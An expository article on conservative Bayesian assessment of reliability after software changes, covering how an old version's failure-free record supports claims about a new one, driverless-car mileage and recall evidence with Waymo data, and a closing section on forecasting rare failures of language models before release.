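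An assessor can't convert the figures from Yin and colleagues directly into φ, because an incomplete fix may leave the program no worse than before, and a correct fix may be part of a release that also adds new functions. Ideally, the assessor would have data from the same developer on how often whole releases increased the rate of dangerous failures, but such increases are very hard to observe when failures are rare.

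Adding a safety check or a separate monitor to an existing system can justify a higher φ, because the new part can catch some situations in which the old system would have failed. Some doubt remains, since the addition may interact badly with the rest of the design. Replacing a component with a more reliable one can make the whole system less reliable if the component's specification misdescribes what the system needs, even though the new component meets that specification more often than the old one did.

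Some program analysis tools can also help by following a very large number of possible paths through a program and estimating how often the result violates a formal specification. If such a tool covered every path in both versions and found a lower pfd for the new one, φ could be close to 1, subject to doubts about the tool and the specification. Statistics on how often the tool had been wrong could help quantify those doubts.

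If none of this evidence gives a convincing value for φ, the assessor can calculate how the conclusion changes with φ, or find the value a more optimistic method would need. In the beta example, no value of φ justifies the shortcut's 8.9 × 10^-6, because even φ = 1 gives 2.63 × 10^-5. To defend the lower figure, the assessor would need further evidence, for example that the old system was fault-free or that the change did not turn frequent failures into rare ones.

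## How much of the old version's record counts for the new one

In the 2020 model, the assessor first turns the old version's record into a belief about its pfd, and only the new version's tests enter the calculation. The assessor therefore can't use that model to calculate how much another million failure-free runs of the old version would count for the new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) observes that in practice assessors often either reuse the whole record or discard it. Salako and colleagues worked out a middle course in 2021 by putting both records into one calculation.

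### Two records in one calculation

Call the old version A and the new version B, with n_A and n_B failure-free runs. The assessor starts with a joint prior, which gives a probability to each pair of pfds, x_A for A and x_B for B. If runs are independent, the likelihood of the two clean records is

(1 − x_A)^(n_A) × (1 − x_B)^(n_B)

The assessor updates the prior with this likelihood. Their confidence that B meets a bound p is then the total posterior probability of all pairs in which x_B is at most p.

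The old version A's record can change an assessor's view of the new version B only if the assessor's prior treats their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) as related. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that both versions have a pfd of 10^-10 or that both have a pfd of 10^-7. Ten million failure-free runs of A reduce the probability that both have a pfd of 10^-7 from 50% to 27%, even though B hasn't run.

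Salako and colleagues again use the worst prior that fits a few stated beliefs. The assessor has confidence θ that each version meets the engineering goal ε, and confidence φ that B is no worse than A. The assessor also gives a lowest possible pfd.

### Reasons to expect an improvement

Different kinds of evidence for φ support different claims. Suppose engineers rebuild system A as system B, to the same specification but with better methods and staff. These improvements usually produce more reliable systems, but that is knowledge about systems in general. B may still be less reliable than A, because A may be an unusually good product of the old methods or B an unusually poor product of the new ones.

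Bug fixes can also support φ, but a fix usually follows a failure, and the 2021 model assumes that A never failed, so it doesn't fully cover them. Salako and colleagues leave records that include failures for later work.

A stronger claim is possible when B is A with an independent safety monitor added. If the monitor can only trigger the safe action, B fails only on demands where A would also have failed, so B's pfd is no higher than A's, whatever A's pfd is.

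The same reasoning applies when the system stays the same and A and B are two environments, such as a harsh test programme and ordinary use. For example, the earlier program that handled rare demands badly would have a pfd of 5 × 10^-5 in tests where those demands made up 10% of the total, but only 6 × 10^-7 in real use where they made up 0.1%. The reasoning holds only if the testers generate each kind of demand realistically and have correctly identified the hard ones.

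Testers often know which demands strain the hardware, but for software faults they may know only which kinds of demand caused more failures in earlier systems. That knowledge supports a claim about average probabilities of failure on demand, which is weaker than a claim about this particular program.

Salako and colleagues turn such evidence into two formal versions of the no-worse-than claim:

- In the first version, B's pfd is no higher than A's with probability φ. The assessor can also restrict the claim to cases in which A's pfd is below some chosen value.
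- The second version divides the possible values of A's pfd into three bands and applies the same φ within each. The top band contains the cases in which A meets its goal.

The first version doesn't specify which cases the doubt applies to, so if φ is 0.95 and θ is 0.9, the whole 5% doubt could fall in cases where A meets its goal. Under the second version, at most 5% of that 90%, or 4.5%, can fall in those cases.

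### A worked case

Suppose that the assessor is 90% sure that each version's pfd is at most 10^-10 and wants 95% confidence that B's is at most 10^-8. No pfd can be below 10^-15. On its own, B would need 75.5 million clean runs, as in the single-system example. The assessor is also 95% sure that B is no worse than A, using the first version of the claim. The worst joint prior then has four points:

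| A's pfd | B's pfd | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | 10^-10 | 0.85 |
| 10^-15 | just above 10^-8 | 0.05 |
| just above 10^-8 | just above 10^-8 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10^-10 | 0.05 |

These points satisfy every stated belief. A meets its goal in the first two rows and B in the first and last, which gives 90% each. B is worse than A only in the second row.

A single clean run of A rules out the last row. If B hasn't run yet, confidence in B is then

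0.85e^(−n_A/10^10) / (0.85e^(−n_A/10^10) + 0.05e^(−n_A/10^15) + 0.05e^(−n_A/10^8))

The next table shows the result for records of different lengths, and how many clean runs B would still need.

| Clean runs of A | Confidence in B before it runs | Clean runs of B needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75.5 million |
| 1 | 89.5% | 81 million |
| 10^7 | 89.9% | 76 million |
| 10^8 | 92.5% | 44 million |
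| 4.6 × 10^8 | 94.1% | 17 million |
| 10^9 | 93.9% | 21 million |
| 10^10 | 86.2% | 112 million |
| 10^11 | 0.08% | 1.02 billion |

A's record helps most at 460 million runs, when it reduces the number of runs needed from B by about 59 million, so roughly eight old runs replace one new one. The ratio is about three to one for a record of 100 million runs and 18 to one for a billion. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, asks how much assessors should "discount" evidence from before a change. No single discount rate would be right in this example, because the rate depends on the length of A's record.

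After 75.5 million failure-free runs of the old version, A, the two-version calculation gives only 92% confidence in the new version, B, and B still needs about 51 million runs of its own. Counting A's runs as B's would be too generous, because an assessor would then accept B at that point without testing it.

A short record for the old version is practically worthless. In another example from Salako and colleagues, the old version of a reactor protection program has handled 100 demands without failure, and the new version needs a probability of failure on demand of at most 10^-4. If the assessor is 90% sure that each version achieves 10^-6 and 99% sure that the new one is no worse than the old, their formula requires the new version to handle about 7,570 demands without failure for 95% confidence. Assessed alone, it would need about 7,550.

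The old record also doesn't help unless φ is higher than θ. In the main example, there is a 10% doubt that B meets its goal. If φ were 0.8, the 20% doubt about the improvement would cover that entire 10%, so the worst prior could make A excellent in every case where B is bad. A's clean runs would then only lower confidence in B. The result is the same for any φ between 0.1 and 0.9, so the old record wouldn't help at the cautious value of 0.5 suggested for repairs.

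At the other extreme, a good record for A can almost replace the separate belief about B. If the assessor has no view on whether B meets its goal, confidence in B starts at 85% and peaks at 94.1% after 529 million failure-free runs of A.

### Why confidence falls again

Confidence in B changes as A's record rules out the rows of the worst prior. The first run rules out the last row, in which A always fails but B is good, so confidence drops slightly. Over the next few hundred million runs, the record rules out the third row, in which both versions just miss the bound, and confidence rises.

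After that, A's record mainly distinguishes a good A from an even better one. A has a 37% chance of completing 10 billion runs without failure if its pfd is 10^-10, and is almost certain to do so if its pfd is 10^-15. The record therefore favours the second row over the first by a factor of 2.7, and the probability of the second row, where B is inadequate, rises to nearly 14%.

The worst prior thus includes a strange belief, which Salako and colleagues paraphrase as "if A turns out to be extremely good, then B must be inadequate". The assessor has stated nothing that rules this belief out, though Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to it, and they agree that experience would not usually support it.

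Confidence is 94% after 460 million clean runs but falls to 86% after 10 billion. Leaving out part of the record to report the higher figure would be a bad solution, because the decline is a sign that the stated beliefs don't specify enough about how B depends on A.

The fall is therefore better understood as a sign of a missing belief than as an error in the method. Some additional beliefs don't stop it. Raising the lowest possible pfd from 10^-15 to 5 × 10^-11 only roughly halves its speed. The second version of the claim, with its three bands, raises the peak only to about 94.4%, because the doubt within the top band can still belong to the cases in which A is best.

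### An improvement however good the old version is

A stronger belief, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) call "unconditional improvement" in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, does prevent the fall. The assessor must have confidence φ that B is no worse than A, whatever A's pfd. Evidence that A is excellent then cannot make the improvement less likely.

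With this belief, confidence in B rises steadily as A's record grows. For a very long record, it approaches

φ(1 − ε)^(n_B) / (φ(1 − ε)^(n_B) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^(n_B))

If B hasn't run, this is φ. A long record of A can therefore raise the assessor's starting confidence in B from θ to at most φ, or from 90% to 95% in the worked case. To reach 99% confidence, B would then need about 167 million clean runs instead of 242 million. A's record can't save more than these 75.5 million runs, even if A has run a trillion times.

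The formula also implies that a regulator who requires only 95% confidence could accept B without testing it. This would be risky, because the remaining 5% covers the possibility that B might fail almost immediately. With 5% doubt, Bishop and colleagues' approximation gives a worst-case expected pfd of about 2 × 10^-5 after 1,000 clean runs, down from 0.05 before testing. A short test of B is therefore valuable even when A's record is very long.

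The stronger belief is reasonable when the change adds a safety monitor, or when engineers have analysed a redesign and shown it to be safer than A. The doubt then comes from possible mistakes in the design or analysis, and those mistakes have little to do with how good A was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also expect φ to exceed θ in many such cases, because an extra safety channel rarely makes a system less safe, whereas a machine-learning system often fails more than its developers hoped.

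The belief that the new version, B, is at least as good as the old one, A, is harder to defend when a different team builds B from scratch. If A's record shows that A was exceptionally good, B is less likely to match it. Even so, A's success gives no reason to think that B will miss its own goal. If the assessor can justify at least 90% confidence that B meets its goal however good A is, worst-case confidence in B can't fall below 90%.

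The 2022 result is of limited practical use because it gives the exact worst case only as A's record becomes infinitely long. In a thesis, Aghazadeh Chakherlou studies unconditional improvement in more detail and finds that it gives less pessimistic claims in a broad range of practical situations.

### When the old version may have had no faults

The methods so far give confidence in a bound on B's pfd, but the public may care more about whether B will ever cause an accident. In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) address this by combining A's record with prior confidence that the design has no faults. They find that A's record can contribute substantially, especially while B has little operating experience. How much it contributes is limited and depends on how strong the evidence is that the change did no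 harm.

Suppose, using figures from Strigini and Povyakalo's single-system model, that an assessor is 90% sure that the old version, A, is fault-free and 95% sure that the new version, B, is no worse, whatever A's probability of failure on demand. Without A's record, the assessor can guarantee only an 85.5% chance (0.95 × 0.9) that B will never fail.

Suppose A has completed a long period without failure. In the worst case, A has a 0.974 chance of surviving another period of the same length. B's chance of surviving such a period is then at least 0.95 × 0.974, or 92.5%, even if B is certain to fail whenever it is worse than A. This lower bound falls to 88.1% for a future period ten times as long, and approaches the original 85.5% for longer periods. A's record therefore helps most with predictions about B's first period in service.

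### When the driving conditions change

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the two-version model to a driverless car whose software stays the same while the season changes. A is now autumn and winter driving in a city, and B is spring and summer driving there. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in A and 9% in B, so the assessor is 90% sure that B is no more dangerous than A. The assessor is also 80% sure that the failure probability per scenario is at most 10^-4 in each season, and wants to show that it is at most 10^-3 in B.

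In their example, the car has handled 200 scenarios in the new season without failure. They report that worst-case confidence rises from 84.4% with no old scenarios to about 89.9% with 1,000 of them. They also estimate that those 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones.

These confidence figures appear too high. The formula that Salako and colleagues published for the same beliefs gives about 83% with no old scenarios and 85% with 1,000. A four-point prior like the one in the worked case satisfies all the stated beliefs and gives 85%, so the worst-case confidence cannot be as high as 89.9%. By the same formula, the 1,000 old scenarios replace about 160 new ones, the same order as the published 120.

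The study uses the plain claim that B is no worse, so its results should also show the later decline. By the 2021 formula, confidence peaks at about 2,200 scenarios from the old version, and beyond about 5,600 it is lower than it would be without the old record. The published graphs stop at 1,000, where confidence is still rising.

The assessor's 90% is also hard to check. Less rain and darkness makes summer driving safer only if rain and darkness cause most of the failures and summer doesn't bring other dangers, such as more cyclists. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to link φ to a measured comparison of the two sets of conditions. They leave changes to the software itself for future work.

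### Many updates in a row

Developers who frequently update software need a method that covers a series of versions, because each version may run for only a short time. The simplest approach is to compare the newest version with an old one that has a long record and reduce φ for every update in between. The table shows how many runs the oldest version's record could save in the worked case. It assumes that this record is extremely long and that each update has a 99% chance of leaving the software no worse, regardless of how earlier updates turned out.

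| Updates since the long record | Chance that no update made the software worse | Most runs of the newest version that the record can save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 242 million |
| 2 | 98% | 172 million |
| 5 | 95% | 78 million |
| 10 | 90.4% | 5 million |
| 11 | 89.5% | none |

After 11 updates, the old version's record supports less than the 90% confidence the assessor already had in the newest version. If each update has only a 95% chance of doing no harm, two updates remove nearly all the confidence the old record would add to that 90%.

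The calculation also assumes that mistakes in judging different updates are unrelated. If the same flawed analysis approves every update, one hidden mistake could affect the whole series. An assessor who can't rule out such links has to add up the doubts, as in the earlier example of five comparisons. For short series with small doubts, this makes little difference. Ten updates at 99% each give 90% instead of 90.4%.

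This approach ignores the records of all the versions in between. A complete method would use a joint prior over the pfds of all the versions and a likelihood that includes every record. The assessor would have to state how likely each update was to do harm and how those risks depend on one another. Some versions will have failed, and some updates will have been made to improve performance rather than safety, so the no-worse-than claim may not apply to them.

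Nobody appears to have solved this general problem. In 2022, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues described the results for one change as a first step towards using experience from several changes. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating experience of several earlier, similar systems to support a claim that a new one is fault-free. The problem is related, but a series of updates also contains information about what changed at each step.

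Robots that update themselves make the problem more urgent. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) survey such systems in *Who Improves the Robot?* and note that a limit on the risk from one round of improvement doesn't limit the risk over a lifetime. If each of 50 successive versions has at most a 0.1% chance of causing harm while in use, the chance that at least one does so may be as high as 5%. Adding the limits this way is valid even if the risks are linked, but each 0.1% must be a valid limit for the version then in use, and estimates from an obsolete version don't establish that.

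Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers work out which assumptions an update invalidates, keep the evidence that doesn't depend on them, and focus new tests on replacing the evidence that does. They consider it an open problem to extend existing safety guarantees to systems that also change their own method of improvement. They warn against repeatedly using the same test results to choose updates, since later versions may then pass because developers selected them to suit those tests.

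Developers can sometimes avoid the chain of comparisons by measuring how much the newest version's behaviour differs from the old one's. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* proposes running successive versions on random inputs from real use and checking by hand only some of the results, with the old version's output as a reference. If B gives the same output as A, it can fail only where A also fails, so

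B's pfd ≤ A's pfd + the probability that their outputs differ

Suppose the old version, A, has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10^-8 with 95% confidence, and the new version, B, gives the same outputs as A on 300 million new inputs. The probability of a difference is then also below 10^-8 with 95% confidence, so B's pfd is below 2 × 10^-8 with at least 90% confidence. The comparison takes as many runs as testing B from scratch, but a computer can compare the outputs without knowing the right answers. The number of updates between A and B doesn't matter, because the developers compare the two versions directly.

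This method works best for small changes. If an update changes the output on 1% of inputs, comparison alone can't bound the new version's failure probability below about 1%, and somebody has to check whether the new outputs are safe. The method is also harder to use for a vehicle, because a small difference in steering changes what the sensors detect next, so recorded inputs from A's drives no longer match what B would have encountered.

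## Driverless cars: miles needed, miles driven and staged release

Developers of driverless cars test new software extensively in simulation, but the public evidence for its safety comes mainly from counts of miles driven and crashes on real roads. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of crash the safety claim covers and how often the software changes.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

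In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published the best-known calculation of how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the classical rule, driverless cars would have to drive ln(20)/(1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

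Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail this test. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After one death the requirement rises to 435 million miles, and after two to 578 million. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles by RAND's method, according to Zhao and colleagues, and such a car would have about 43 deaths over that distance.

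The calculation treats every mile as a trial of the same car in the same conditions. In practice, developers change the software during testing and send the cars to new cities. The formula gives 275 million miles whether or not the software changes, so it can't show how much evidence the early miles provide about the current car.

Zhao and colleagues partly defend this assumption. If a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents, the car's overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while the machine-learning software changes. They call this only a first approximation, because new driving software changes which dangers the subsystem has to catch.

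### What one death does to the requirement

Zhao and colleagues recalculated the required mileage with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The requirement falls from 275 million fatality-free miles to 69 million if the assessor has 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but rises to 476 million if that prior confidence is only 10%.

A single death removes the advantage of the strong prior. By the same formula, the assessor with 90% confidence then needs about 1.56 billion miles in total, more than three times the classical figure of 435 million. If the death occurred just as a company completed its 69 million miles, and the company attributed it to bad luck, it would have to drive another 1.5 billion miles without another death.

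The penalty is this large because the worst prior puts the favourable 90% at the lowest fatality rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10^-15 per mile. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if every vehicle were that safe, the country would have one road death about every 300 years. If the lowest rate is instead 10^-12 per mile, which would mean about three deaths a year nationwide, the number of miles required after one death falls to about 920 million.

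Neither rate is credible if the count includes deaths that other drivers cause. A speeding driver can hit a robotaxi waiting at a red light, and no software can prevent every such crash. The assessor therefore has to decide in advance which deaths count and apply the same rule to the human drivers in the comparison.

CBI also becomes a poor choice once there are many deaths. After 43 deaths, an assessor with a flat prior needs 6.4 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, while a CBI assessor needs 79 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference on public safety grounds. But 43 deaths are enough data to outweigh most reasonable priors, so the extra 73 billion miles seem to result mainly from how little the assessor has stated about the prior.

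### What Waymo's miles support

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

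| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are enough to put a useful upper bound on Waymo's rate. If the expected number were above 7.75, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be less than 5%. If the human figure is taken as exact, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is therefore at least 87% lower than the human rate, with 95% confidence. The count may be slightly too low, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and cannot always get the report in time.

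Peer-reviewed comparisons over fewer miles also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, both by Kusano and colleagues. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. In the later comparison, over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars.

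The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison in four cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The institute also criticised the federal system for collecting the data. No national rule requires companies to report how far their driverless cars travel, and most publish little or nothing, so outsiders depend on Waymo's own mileage figures.

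Other drivers seem to cause most of the crashes that remain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that Waymo's cars probably could not have prevented most of them.

In January, Zipper (2026) was unconvinced that robotaxis were safer than human drivers (*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). That doubt is now hard to sustain for injuries on city streets, but Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, the cities it covers have hardly any snow, and the available data do not allow an adjustment for the time of day. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

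Zipper's doubt still holds for deaths. Waymo gives no separate fatality rate because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. No complete public count exists, but news reports describe several fatal crashes involving Waymo cars. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, lists one in San Francisco in January 2025, and Boing Boing (2025) reports another in Tempe, near Phoenix, that September. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a third, in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo's data does not cover that city or month.

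Waymo's 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. With no deaths, Waymo would be close to passing their test, if all those miles counted as the record of one car. But there were two fatal crashes, so the best estimate is 0.74 per 100 million miles and the 95% upper bound is 2.3, which is about twice the national death rate. The comparison is rough, because the national rate counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes rural roads and freeways. Even so, the mileage can't show whether Waymo's cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers.

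### Why injuries give an answer sooner

The mileage needed is inversely proportional to the rate an assessor wants to rule out, so rates of common events can be tested much sooner. The table applies the classical rule to Waymo's human benchmarks and, for deaths, to the national rate. The last column assumes the fleet keeps driving at its spring 2026 pace. Waymo (2026) gave its total through March as just over 220 million miles, so the cars drove about 50 million miles in the following three months.

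| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles for 95% confidence | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.5 days |
| Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

A real fleet will have some injury crashes, but they don't lengthen the test much. Two injury crashes in 2 million miles give an upper bound of 3.15 per million, which is still below the human rate. If Waymo installed a new version on every car, it could check within a week that the version injured people less often than human drivers do.

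To estimate deaths from injuries, an assessor has to assume that the same fraction of crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 82% lower than that of human drivers, which would imply about 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Its rate of serious crashes is 95% lower, which would imply about 0.06. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three because only about one in 60 of Waymo's injury crashes is serious, compared with about one in 18 for human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions.

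The trend towards milder crashes may not extend to deaths. At 0.06 per 100 million miles, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in Waymo's record would be only about 1%, but news reports describe two. These crashes are a good reason not to rely on the lower estimate, although two are too few to establish a different ratio and the benchmarks do not match exactly.

Waymo points out that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distracted driving, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. But software can have faults that rarely cause injuries but cause severe ones when they do. For example, a car that drives past a stopped school bus could hit a child stepping into the road, but it will usually hit nobody, so the fault hardly affects the injury rate.

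Developers also count disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. Disengagements are more common than injuries but even more weakly linked to deaths. Zhao and colleagues think the trend in disengagements is useful for planning tests but should not be used to support safety claims.

### Releasing cars in stages

A company with a new car has no long record of operation. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) suggests that the company show only that an accident is unlikely during the next stage of operation, rather than that the accident rate is extremely low. If that stage passes without an accident, the record supports a longer stage.

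The method uses Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case survival formula, in which the chance of an accident-free future depends on prior confidence and on the ratio of future to past operation. The assessor chooses an acceptable risk and finds k, the largest ratio that keeps the risk below that level. The next stage can be up to k times as long as all past operation. Bishop and colleagues call this limit the "confidence horizon".

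In one example, evidence from simulations and closed tracks makes the assessor 80% sure that a car has at most one accident per 100 million km. The assessor wants a 90% chance of no accident in each new stage, so k is 3. Each test car drives 10,000 km a month.

| Month | Cars on the road | Accident-free car-months by the end | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
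| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the company then keeps the fleet at nine cars, it can run them for another 39/9 ≈ 4.3 months before it has to reassess. By then the longer record will support a further stage.

The formula strictly requires 80% confidence that the car never has an accident, but Bishop and colleagues treat a very low accident rate as equivalent over a short period. At one accident per 100 million km, the risk of an accident in the first 100 car-months is 1%, well below the 10% allowed. After 1,000 car-months, the risk from that rate alone would reach the 10% limit, so the company would need evidence that the accident rate is even lower.

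In the first month there is no driving record yet, so the guaranteed chance of avoiding an accident depends on the prior alone. That chance is about 80%, which is a good reason to start with one car.

Staged release limits the harm if the assessor is wrong, but it doesn't make the car safer. Suppose the car actually averages one accident every 100,000 km. If the company released a thousand cars at once, it could expect about a hundred accidents in the first month. Under the staged plan, the cars would drive only 130,000 km in three months, with a 73% chance of at least one accident, and the company would stop after the first.

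Mass production shortens the horizon because new vehicles use up the allowed operation faster. In another example, five vehicles run for 24 months without an accident at a restricted site, such as a factory or mine, and the assessor is 92% sure they have no dangerous fault. For a 95% chance of no accident, k is 5, so the 120 vehicle-months already completed allow five times as many again, or 600. That would last the five pilot vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if ten new vehicles start work every month. If the company adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never drops below 15.4 months.

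A single accident reduces the worst-case confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, because an accident in the first 100,000 km would be alarming if the target is one per 100 million km. But it makes the method unusable later, because even a car that exactly meets the target has a 10% chance of an accident within about 10 million km and a 50% chance within 70 million km. Waymo's fleet has driven about 437 million km.

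The method is more useful for a new vehicle or a new city, where companies already proceed in stages. In July 2026, Waymo announced that driverless cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would carry only employees at first, while its new Hyundai model would drive with a specialist on board. A small fleet may not meet all the conditions that a larger one will. One test car can't sample every region, and a summer trial provides little evidence about winter driving. The company also has to keep the cars unchanged or show that each change does no harm.

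### Recalls and the miles that still count

Waymo's cars have changed over time. In the United States, a company files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when it finds a safety defect, even if a software update fixes it. Waymo filed one in December 2025 because its cars could drive past stopped school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) gives 17 November 2025 as the date when Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars.

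The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. There could be more incidents after the update even if it lowered the rate, because the cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone, compared with 171 million in all the years before. The total number of incidents is not public, and NHTSA has not reached a conclusion.

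A second fault, on freeways, led Waymo to recall almost 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several drove into closed construction zones (ABC7, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*), and Waymo filed another recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026) counts 11 such entries in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. In late November Waymo still had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways.

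According to Waymo, the closed-lane fault caused no collisions or injuries. It therefore adds no failures to a record that counts only accidents, but 11 to one that counts dangerous manoeuvres. Bishop and colleagues allow either definition of failure, but counting dangerous manoeuvres reveals such faults much sooner.

If every recall restarted the count, Waymo would not reach 275 million miles at its current pace. WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) reports that the June recall was the company's fourth in 28 months, an average of one every seven months. The fleet drives about 120 million miles in that time. Ordinary software releases would restart the count even more often.

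Waymo avoids the problem by pooling the miles of all its releases, because smaller groups would give less precise results. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but it doesn't show that the next release is safe. Waymo assesses that separately before each release.

For injury crashes, restarting the count after an update matters little, because a new version can drive enough miles in a few days. For deaths, the old miles matter, and how much they count depends on how sure the assessor is that the update did no harm. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles to show that it matches human drivers. An assessor who is 99% sure needs about 19 million miles from the new version, and one who is 80% sure needs about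 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed for a new car because this version of the method replaces the assessor's belief that the new software meets its goal with the weaker belief that it is no worse than the old.

A newly found fault can also weaken the prior. If the school-bus incidents reduced the assessor's confidence from 90% to 70%, the required mileage would rise from 69 million to about 194 million miles, even if nobody had died and every earlier mile still counted.

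The freeway fault has less effect on claims about city streets. While the cars stay off freeways, they don't encounter the closed lanes that caused the trouble, and the miles driven on streets still reflect the service passengers use. Those miles can't show that the new remedy works when the cars return to freeways. That evidence has to come from tests with closed lanes and from freeway driving after the update.

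## AI models that are replaced or retrained every few months

Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can change even more often than a robotaxi's software. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it within a year, about one every ten weeks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Retraining can also affect a model's answer to any question, whereas most software repairs change only a small part of a program.

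### Ten thousand tests and a billion uses

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which are sets of test queries meant to reveal dangerous or unwanted behaviour. If 10,000 runs produce no bad outcome, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or up to 300,000 bad outcomes in a billion uses. An assessor with a flat prior would expect about 100,000 and would put the chance of none at 1 in 100,000.

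Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). At a billion queries a day, users send 10,000 in less than a second.

This traffic could also supply evidence much faster than any aircraft fleet. Showing a failure probability below 10^-9 per query with 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free queries, which users would send in three days. After 90 days without a failure, the bound would be about 3 × 10^-11, which still allows roughly one failure a month. The evidence comes only after release, and accumulating enough operating time is easier than defining a failure, noticing every one, and showing that the record still applies to the next model.

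### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures before release. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request hundreds of times and then comply. The method relies on a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sending the query many times, or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a given answer.

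These probabilities show a tester how close a language model came to failing, even when its answer was correct. The tester can see, for example, that one query has a one in a million chance of a bad answer and another has a one in ten thousand chance. A correct answer from a deterministic program doesn't provide this information, because the program either fails on an input or doesn't.

The next step is to model how the highest elicitation probability rises as the sample grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that for large n, −log Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in n. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test set and extend it to larger n.

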